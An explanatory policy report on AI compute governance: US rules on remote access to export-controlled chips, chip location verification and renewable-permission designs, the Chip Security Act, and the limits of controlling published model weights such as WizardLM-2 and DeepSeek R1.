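Section 744.24 applies when someone exports or re-exports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. If a company in Texas installs American chips and rents them to Tencent over the internet, the chips never leave the United States, so no step requires an export licence.

Tan thinks Chinese companies probably already use some American clouds, although there is little public information about this. Restricting only foreign data centres gives them a reason to use American clouds more. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also legally build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

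The Remote Access Security Act would close both gaps by extending the legal definition of an export to remote access. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chips were, and punish a provider that supplied computing power without one. Continuing an unlicensed service would be an offence even for a provider that never intended to buy another chip.

The act would give BIS this authority but not require BIS to use it. Tan argues that the authority alone might help American negotiators, who could seek concessions by threatening to restrict Chinese companies' cloud access. If BIS did write rules, providers would have to verify their customers and end users. BIS could enforce those rules at data centres in the United States through inspections and court orders, which it can't easily use in Malaysia.

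The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which was awaiting Senate review on 26 November 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly warned that the bill would expose the company, its customers and its distributors to significant legal risks.

### What companies did in the first two weeks

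Suppliers quickly went further than BIS required. The Korea Daily, citing CNBC, reports that sellers of Nvidia chips told specialised AI cloud companies that they couldn't buy the chips if they rented any computing power to Chinese businesses. CNBC's account comes from two unnamed people. It isn't clear from the report which sellers took part or whether Nvidia told them to.

BIS lets a data centre rent up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies without a licence, and more with one. The sellers' condition has no such allowance. It is also stricter than Nvidia's earlier condition, which required cloud providers to do most of their business outside China.

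A seller has good commercial reasons to be so strict. It would need to know a great deal about a data centre to confirm that the centre's Chinese customers were using 11 million TPP and not 13 million. Refusing any provider with Chinese customers is much simpler, and other buyers are waiting. CNBC reported that sellers were already looking for new customers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants.

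Nvidia also began collecting information that could help it enforce such conditions. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that specialised AI cloud companies had to name their customers and state each customer's capacity needs before Nvidia would allocate chips. Nvidia could also take back chips if the data centre they were meant for fell behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published these terms. Export controls may not be the only reason for the terms, since a supplier with more orders than chips also wants to know which buyers can use the chips soonest.

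The reported halt in server shipments to Southeast Asia also went beyond the rule. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, writes that data centres in the four countries concerned now need licences to receive Nvidia's chips, but are not banned from receiving them. A company in Singapore with no Chinese customers could still apply for a licence, but it would be of little use while suppliers refused to ship.

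The largest estimate of the damage comes from SemiAnalysis, which counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about ten times the value of Tencent's deal in Japan. Some of this business may not be lost, since projects waiting for a licence may still go ahead in March. Two weeks is also too short to distinguish permanent losses from initial caution.

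#### Training may move to China

SemiAnalysis also predicts that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad. This would be consistent with the rule's design. Although the threshold covers both activities, a company can divide its users among many small data centres, each below 12 million TPP, while training needs a large, closely connected cluster.

To train models in China, Chinese companies would need more chips there. They could use licensed H200s, Huawei's chips or smuggled Nvidia chips. Licensed H200s depend on the Chinese government, which had let in only a small part of what BIS approved. Huawei's chips are harder to use for training. The rule may therefore make smuggling more profitable, unless the Chinese government responds by letting in more H200s.

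Tan sees a possible benefit for the US in this. When Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad, they had less reason to accept conditions on buying the older H200. Without that alternative, a licence to buy H200s is worth more to them, so US negotiators can ask for more in return.

### Should the US have kept this lever in reserve?

The first argument for the rule is consistency. If the US government won't let a Chinese company buy a Blackwell chip because of what the company could do with it, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same chip remotely. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls, Tan reports. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

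Supporters also argue on commercial grounds that American developers have spent billions of dollars on their models, and that cheap access to the same chips could help Chinese competitors catch up and take their customers. Nvidia argues that access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. There is some support for both views. Alibaba and ByteDance remained Nvidia users while they rented its chips, but they used those chips to train models that compete with American ones.

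Tan argues that the US should wait because it can use a cloud cut-off "only once". An early cut-off would gain little, and the US couldn't threaten Chinese companies with one later, when their AI may be more dangerous. A cut-off could also push China to replace American chips sooner.

The strength of this argument depends on how much Chinese developers would have kept relying on US chips. Their government was already pressing them to use Chinese chips, so the lever would probably have weakened even if the US had never used it. But Huawei is years away from replacing Nvidia's chips, so a cut-off in 2028 might still have hurt these developers.

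The November rule also differs somewhat from the single, sudden cut-off that Tan had in mind, because BIS can license some rentals, refuse others, and make each licence conditional on good behaviour. If it approves many, Chinese companies will keep renting and BIS will keep some leverage. The sellers' reaction makes this harder, because even if BIS permits a data centre to serve Tencent, it can't easily force a nervous supplier to sell chips to that data centre.

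Tan lists several other drawbacks. China could retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Governments in Southeast Asia may resent US control over data centres on their territory, and companies there could turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. China has few AI chips to spare for export now, so the risk of companies switching is greater over five years than over one.

#### What American intelligence might lose

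The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan argues that cloud rentals might therefore help US agencies learn about Chinese AI progress, and that Congress should weigh this benefit before closing off access.

The argument is much stronger for American clouds than for the rentals that the November rule restricts. INF Tech used a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent chose a Japanese provider. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies can collect less there. US intelligence might gain if the rule pushed these companies into American clouds, but if they moved their training to China, it would no longer get whatever information it had been able to collect from their rentals abroad.

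Licensing gives officials another source of information. A provider that applies to keep a Chinese customer has to tell BIS about that customer, whereas BIS previously had no general right to know. Licence applications could show which companies are renting the most computing power and where, though they won't show how good a Chinese company's model is.

### Can BIS enforce it?

According to Tan, the US Government Accountability Office has found that BIS is already stretched by enforcing controls on physical chips. BIS must now also deal with rental contracts, which involve no shipments to trace. A Chinese company can rent through a front company, disguise its internet address or divide its work among several data centres. Most of the burden of detecting such evasion will fall on providers, who earn money from the same customers.

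The headquarters test also leaves a gap, because a start-up with Chinese founders and investors may have its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company in China. Providers have to investigate Chinese ownership and control, but it's hard to say how much Chinese influence would bring such a company under the rule.

BIS can put pressure on governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the US may restrict imports from it, require more licences for chips going there or blacklist the companies involved. These threats may persuade a government to help with inspections, but carrying them out against a country such as Malaysia would also hurt American cloud companies, which have large investments there.

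Responsibility for the rule is also in some doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, says the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen such an arrangement. BIS will have to interpret and enforce a rule that other officials wrote.

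#### Were earlier rentals legal?

Providers that served Chinese customers before November also have to worry about how the rule treats earlier data-centre deployments. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of those deployments. Many providers had relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 position that cloud computing was not subject to export rules.

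BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, which already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese parents. Whether those earlier controls covered chips rented to such companies may depend on the meaning of "for". If a data centre bought chips specifically to rent to Tencent, BIS could argue that the supplier exported them for Tencent and should have had a licence. The data centre could reply that it bought the chips for itself and sold Tencent a service that BIS had said it didn't regulate.

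This uncertainty could deter applications from the providers that BIS most needs to hear from. To keep a large Chinese customer after 17 February, a provider has to apply for a licence and describe the service it has been supplying. If BIS might treat that service as an earlier violation, the provider's lawyers may advise it to drop the customer quietly instead of applying.

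## Location checks and switch-off controls built into chips

The November rule on remote access gives BIS no way to check whether a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre is still in Malaysia, or to turn it off. Engineers could build some of these controls into the chip. Requiring a chip to report its location, or to get new permission every month, would allow oversight to continue after the one-time sale.

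How much control this gives depends on the design:

| Control | What it adds to a sale | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows roughly where the chip is | Working prototype, and a tool from Nvidia on over 100,000 chips |
| Activity check | Shows how much computing the chip does, or what kind | Research |
| Renewable permission | Stops or slows the chip unless someone renews its permission | Proposals |

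Location and activity checks only produce information, which a regulator has to act on. Of these controls, only a renewable permission could end a chip's use in another country.

### How a ping limits the distance

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that people can fake them. Most proposals instead time a message, or "ping", between the chip and a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark:

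1. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows which chip replied, so a different machine closer to the landmark can't answer in its place.

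The delay then limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes t milliseconds and the signal covers v kilometres per millisecond, the distance d is at most:

d = v × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a signal that makes a round trip in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server timing it. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer to use because part of the route might use radio, which is faster than fibre.

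Suppose Nvidia chips go to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore, which rules out Shenzhen but not Bangkok or Jakarta.

A slow reply reveals much less about where the chip is. Indirect cable routes, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all add delay, and every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. If the chip in Johor took 20 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen, even though it hadn't moved. The landmark can send many pings and use the fastest reply. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip has to be within each landmark's limit.

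An owner can delay a chip's replies to make it look further from a landmark than it is, but not closer. AI Frontiers notes that such delays would make the area of possible locations suspiciously large, perhaps the whole globe, which would alert a regulator.

### How accurate the method is

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the method a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city.

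These figures are estimates of a chip's likely position and depend on typical network delays. Proving by the speed of light alone that a chip is within 32 km of a landmark would require a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds. The landmark would have to be very close to the chip, with almost no delay along the way.

A small team has demonstrated the method on an Nvidia H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the work took a few weeks and used publicly available software. The foundation's 60-mile figure describes the method in general, not this demonstration. The landmarks were ordinary servers in Google's cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers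 in smuggling crackdown*). Alphabet has no reason to fake the location of its own chips, so its use is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a smuggler.

Landmarks would be cheap by the industry's standards. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the international price in October 2026, $12.5 million would buy about 21 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

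#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest known deployment of location checks is Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia introduced in 2025 to report on its customers' chips. It locates chips using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026.

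On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. During an audit, these customers could then show BIS where their chips were. Nvidia will also keep visiting sites after delivery, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't given a start date, named the chips covered or explained what happens to a company that refuses. Such a company could lose its status as an official partner. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that Nvidia made monitoring a condition of that status in Southeast Asia. Use of the tool would then depend, like Nvidia's other conditions, on the customer's need for future chips.

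The signed replies that make the tool hard to fool reportedly work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the H200, the only recent Nvidia chip that BIS has been licensing for China in large numbers. The H100 demonstration suggests that older chips could sign replies too, so the limit may come from Nvidia's software rather than its hardware.

### What a location can't tell a regulator

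Location checks help enforce rules on where chips go, but they don't identify who is using a chip. When Shanghai-based INF Tech rented Blackwell chips in Indonesia, every chip could have passed an hourly location check. The checks therefore do very little to enforce the November rule on remote access, which depends on who the customer is.

Location checks would, however, have helped detect the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. A dummy with a genuine serial number can satisfy an inspector who reads labels, but it can't sign a reply with the real chip's key. If the real chip signs from somewhere else, the landmark will measure a longer delay.

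A smuggler's simplest response is to disconnect the chips. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that this would still be a big improvement for BIS, which could investigate the chips that stopped responding and stop worrying about the rest. How much it would help depends on how many chips stop responding for innocent reasons. At Meta's failure rate of 9 per cent a year, a group of 100,000 chips would lose about 25 on an average day. A smuggler could claim that missing chips had broken, but a company with twice the usual failure rate would stand out, and an inspector could ask to see the broken chips. Some secure data centres also keep their machines off the internet, so a regulator would have to visit them.

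The other risk is that someone fakes a chip's reply. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Nvidia puts the secret key on the chip itself, where it is very hard to remove. Nvidia has reportedly said that well-resourced adversaries could still make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. Burga thinks this would be very difficult at scale. That difficulty may stop a smuggler who has to disguise thousands of chips, but a government with its own laboratories is harder to stop. Burga would not rely on any of these mechanisms to make exports to China or Russia safe.

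### Checking what a chip is doing

A chip could also keep a signed record of its work. The simplest version is a meter that counts operations, much as a cloud provider counts a tenant's chip-hours. Burga suggests that metering could detect forbidden uses without revealing a customer's data.

A regulator could learn very little from one chip's meter. In a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 48,000 H100s, each chip performs about 2 × 10²¹ operations over 60 days. A chip used to answer customers' questions for the same 60 days could record a similar total. To identify the training run, the regulator would need records from thousands of chips and some way of telling which had worked together.

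Chips already report measurements that could help a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari used such data to recognise training, and Fleet Intelligence collects data on the health of its customers' machines. But a dishonest owner could alter the software that takes the measurements, so a regulator would want the chip itself to cryptographically sign them.

A manufacturer could also limit what a chip can do from the start. Burga mentions selling chips in fixed sets, so that a buyer can't easily combine them into a cluster large enough to train an advanced model. This needs no reports or contact with the buyer, but nobody can tighten the limit after the sale.

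### A permission that runs out

A chip could require a permission that must be renewed, as Synopsys's chip-design software does with its yearly keys. If the permission lapsed, the chip would stop or slow down.

In a simple design, the chip would store its own identity number, a code for recognising genuine permissions, and a meter showing how much of the current permission was left. The issuer would sign a permission for that chip, covering a period of time or a number of operations. The chip would check the signature and top up its meter. The data centre's staff could load the permission from a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection, which is why proposals often call this "offline licensing".

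Burga leaves open whether the chip's maker, the exporter or a government agency would issue the permissions. If Nvidia issued them, a US order to stop would go through Nvidia, as it now goes through cloud providers. If BIS issued them, it could switch the chips off itself, and foreign buyers would know that their data centres could run only as long as a US agency allowed.

A cut-off takes effect only when a chip's current permission expires, so shorter permissions make it faster. Suppose a company starts a 60-day training run on the day its chips receive new permissions, and the issuer then decides not to renew them. With seven-day permissions, the run would stop when it was about 12 per cent complete, whereas 90-day permissions would let the company finish with a month to spare. Short permissions also make accidental shutdowns more likely, since a ten-day failure of the issuer's systems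 would stop every chip that relied on seven-day permissions.

A lapsed permission needn't stop the chip completely. Burga describes slowing the connections between chips, which would hurt large training runs most. A trillion-parameter model requires a 2-terabyte exchange after each training step, which would take more than half an hour over a link limited to 1 gigabyte a second. Jobs small enough to fit on one chip could still run.

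No exported AI chip is publicly known to need renewed permission to keep working, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches. Burga expects some of these mechanisms to need years of research before they are secure. According to AI Frontiers, disabling chips in forbidden places might require much larger technical changes than locating them.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, has pushed for such controls the longest. In 2025 he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that May, included only the tracking. Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

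### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Act would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a way to check whether someone has illegally diverted them to a forbidden country. It would not require a way to disable the chips remotely.

The Commerce Department would choose among several kinds of mechanism:

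| Mechanism | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone visits and counts the chips | The owner may have time to prepare |
| Company attestation | The company declares where its chips are | The company may be wrong or lying |
| Location ping | The chip signs a reply and a landmark times it | It doesn't work on chips that are offline |

The choice matters because the department could comply with the Act without requiring a ping. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the Act refers only to "periodic" inspections. Owners who know the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, so Rehman wants some visits at random or at very short notice.

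Commerce would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement and to write a rule on reporting. Rehman notes that the original bill allowed 180 days for each. The reporting rule would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted location, or showed signs of tampering.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to decide whether to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be until late 2030. These might never include a renewable permission. According to CSIS, a draft of the bill put off slowing chips down until after a feasibility study and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

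By early December the Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said in November that consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act along with two other chip bills. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one, and negotiators could still change the Act's wording.

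### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, trade groups argued that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, called this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale without first deploying it.

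Foster says Nvidia was much more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, Newsroom America reports. Foster, a sponsor of the bill, is the only public source for these conversations.

Nvidia's later decisions support him on the basic point, since a company is unlikely to make a location tool compulsory for its foreign cloud customers if it thinks the tool can't work. "Untested" is still partly fair, because Nvidia's tool has so far run mostly on the chips of customers who chose to install it. No one has publicly shown that it can catch an owner who is trying to fool it.

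Nvidia's public position has also changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg described Nvidia's new compliance measures as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls.

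### More exports in return for checks

Supporters also present verification as a way to allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS must now choose between refusing many honest buyers and letting more chips leak to China. If buyers could prove where their chips were, BIS could approve more sales and focus its investigators on suspicious cases.

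Under rules that BIS published in January 2025, companies in many countries could each import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposes cutting this limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. The November 2026 rule rescinded most of the framework that this proposal relied on, but BIS could offer a similar bargain through its new licences for Southeast Asia.

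Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved. He also worried that the new rules would slow business with customers who had already passed proper checks.

The Act would give customers less than Burga's bargain, because its main requirement would apply to exported chips even if BIS loosened no other control. If BIS kept refusing the same buyers, exports wouldn't increase as promised, but customers would still be subject to the checks.

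### Kill switches and backdoors

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal security. Critics of location checks compare them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal that would have let the government read encrypted communications.

Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025, after members of Congress had proposed tracking them. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and that both were bad ideas. Transformer reports that Nvidia saw tracking and backdoors as part of the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers lose trust in the company.

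Location checks and switch-off controls are technically different. In a location check, a landmark server times a signed reply from the chip. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. The server can't read the customer's data or stop the chip, so supporters of the Act are right that location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

A foreign buyer may still worry that Congress will go beyond location checks. Once chips report regularly to an American company, requiring them to obtain permission as well would be a smaller step than it is today, and Foster has said that he wants to take it.

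Renewable permissions deserve more of the suspicion directed at kill switches. An owner can defeat a kill switch by disconnecting the chip so that the shutdown signal never arrives, but a chip that needs renewable permission stops working if it doesn't receive a renewal. This makes permissions much better for enforcement but much worse for a hospital or bank whose supplier is caught up in a trade dispute. The issuer would also be a valuable target for hackers, who could license smuggled chips by stealing its signing key or shut down legal chips by blocking its systems for long enough.

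With a switch-off control, someone else could disable an export-controlled chip against its owner's wishes. Supporters sometimes point out that people accept remote disabling on their phones, but the owner of a stolen iPhone is the one who decides to lock it. A chip buyer with an alternative might refuse to accept the risk, and China has been trying to give its companies one, though Huawei's chips still lag far behind.

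### Chips already sold

The Act's main requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An old chip that stayed with its first foreign buyer would not be covered, but a second-hand sale could bring it under the rule if the seller obeyed the law.

Nvidia might be able to add location checks to many of these older chips with a software update, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. But the chips' owners would have to install it, and smugglers would have strong reasons not to. Honest data centre operators might install it to keep their technical support and their place in the queue for new chips.

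Chips installed before a rule took effect would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as the industry grew, but they would still be enough for some dangerous uses.

Adding a renewable permission to an old chip would be harder than adding a location check, even if the hardware allowed it, because few owners would install an update that let someone else stop their chips unless refusing meant losing something they needed more.

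## Releasing model weights

Model weights are a file, so unlike a chip, they can be in many places at once. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy, run it on their own machines, change it and pass it on. The developer of such an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies, or correct or delete them.

Publishing model weights is the clearest one-time lever, because the file doesn't wear out and its users never have to come back to the developer. A chip seller can still refuse a customer's next order, and the chips it has already sold eventually break.

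### WizardLM-2: from upload to private copies

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing announced WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and published its weights. Microsoft took the weights down within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which quotes The Information, reports that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve models before publication and that the researchers had skipped a step. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, the researchers said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or threatening text.

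Several people had already downloaded the weights and put them back online, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. On 16 April, the day the researchers explained the withdrawal, one copy of the largest model, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, went up on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

Others then published modified versions. The largest model has 141 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and takes up about 280 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. mlx-community's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* cut that to about 80 gigabytes by storing most of the numbers in 4 bits, and MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* offered versions at 2 to 8 bits. Each is a different file from the original, so a website that searched only for exact copies would miss them.

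Nobody knows how many private copies exist. After the researchers' older models also disappeared, ethanc8 listed replacements in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024) and asked anyone with others on their hard disk to upload them.

#### What the withdrawal achieved

Microsoft removed the official source, which probably deterred some cautious companies. Anyone else who wanted the weights had to trust a stranger's copy. ethanc8 had not checked the listed mirrors against the originals and advised caution.

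The withdrawal also attracted attention. OctoAI, which hosted AI models for customers, had just begun to offer WizardLM-2 and kept doing so. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed the model was toxic. OctoAI had an outside firm, Vijil, test the model for toxicity. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.3 per cent across nine categories, compared with 89.5 per cent for the model Microsoft had built it from.

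OctoAI was selling access to the model, and the tests covered offensive text, not other risks such as help with hacking. Still, the results suggest that this mistake did little harm. Microsoft could not have recalled the model even if they had been terrible.

More than two years later, alpindale's copy was still online and was downloaded 9,808 times in a month, though one user can account for many of those downloads. Commercial hosting lasted almost as long. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, shows that no provider has served the model since 18 November 2026. The hosts had probably lost interest in an old model, but anyone who has the file can still run it.

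### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model through an app and website, which sent users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, and also as weights that anyone could download. Regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against the hosted service.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. It had also removed its app from Italian app stores, but the website still worked. On 30 January the Garante ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. It called their reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The ban was still in force a year later,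 according to Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026).

After an initial recommendation from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app from 15 February. People who already had the app or used the website could keep using them, though the commission advised them not to enter personal information (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended*, 2025).

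In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' questions without their consent to Volcano, a ByteDance subsidiary. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the transferred text, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, publish a privacy policy in Korean and improve its security. Such recommendations have the force of a correction order if a company accepts them within ten days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted, and downloads resumed on 28 April. By then it had let users opt out of having their text used for training. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the commission had not yet confirmed that the text sent to Volcano had been deleted.

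| | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First measure | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | Recommendation to suspend the app |
| New app downloads | DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app | Stopped for ten weeks |
| Existing users | Website still worked when the Garante acted | Could carry on |
| Published weights | Not covered | Not covered |
| What followed | Ban still in force in January 2026 | DeepSeek changed its service and the app returned |

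South Korea got DeepSeek to change how its service worked for existing users. It could do this because DeepSeek ran the servers and evidently wanted to keep operating there.

Neither regulator could have done the same with the weights. A company in Milan could download R1 and run it on its own machines without sending users' data to DeepSeek. That would resolve the Garante's main complaint, so the Italian order didn't need to cover the weights to address it. India's technology minister proposed a similar arrangement, hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks.

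Local hosting doesn't fix faults in the model itself, though. In August 2025 the US Department of Energy banned DeepSeek's models from all its devices, including weights that staff had downloaded. It could do that because it controls the devices. A regulator applying the same ban to a whole country would have to find every copy.

Christakis and Raj cite a US government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release. Measures against the app therefore did little to slow the spread of the models, though the figure is worldwide and doesn't show whether Italians or Koreans switched from the app to the weights.

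### Why export controls left published weights alone

BIS first tried to control exports of model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to a Brazilian company, for example, and BIS would normally have refused. Recipients in 18 allied countries were largely exempt.

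BIS never enforced this requirement, and it removed the classification along with most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

BIS had exempted open-weight models from the start. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) attributes this to their smaller computational size. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since refusing a foreign company a licence for a model achieves very little if it can download a better one for free. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time anyone, in any country, released a more powerful open model.

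China's government proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. They would apply when a company deploys overseas a model that contains restricted technology. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

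Both governments accepted that a licence can't bring back a published file, but they differed over unpublished ones. Under the US rule, a developer could have published a new model without a licence. China's exemption covers what is already public, and the draft offers "simplified licensing" for other open-source exports, so a developer might still need permission before releasing a new model with restricted technology.

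The Chinese draft also does not cover access through an API, a website or an app. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to hand over the weights, but could keep serving foreign customers from its own machines, where it can still cut them off. Officials had been discussing since June whether to keep the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). A strict version would hurt Chinese developers, who have won many users abroad through low prices and improving models. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November.

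### How many chips a large open model needs

Someone who has the weights still needs a machine with enough memory to hold them. If a model has P billion parameters stored at b bits each, and each chip has M gigabytes of memory, the minimum number of chips is roughly:

1.2 × P × b ÷ (8 × M)

The factor of 1.2 adds 20% for the model's working memory, which is enough for light use. Long documents or many simultaneous users need more. The table uses Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, and rounds up.

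| Model | Parameters | H200s at 8 bits | H200s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B (2024) | 141 billion | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 9 | 5 |
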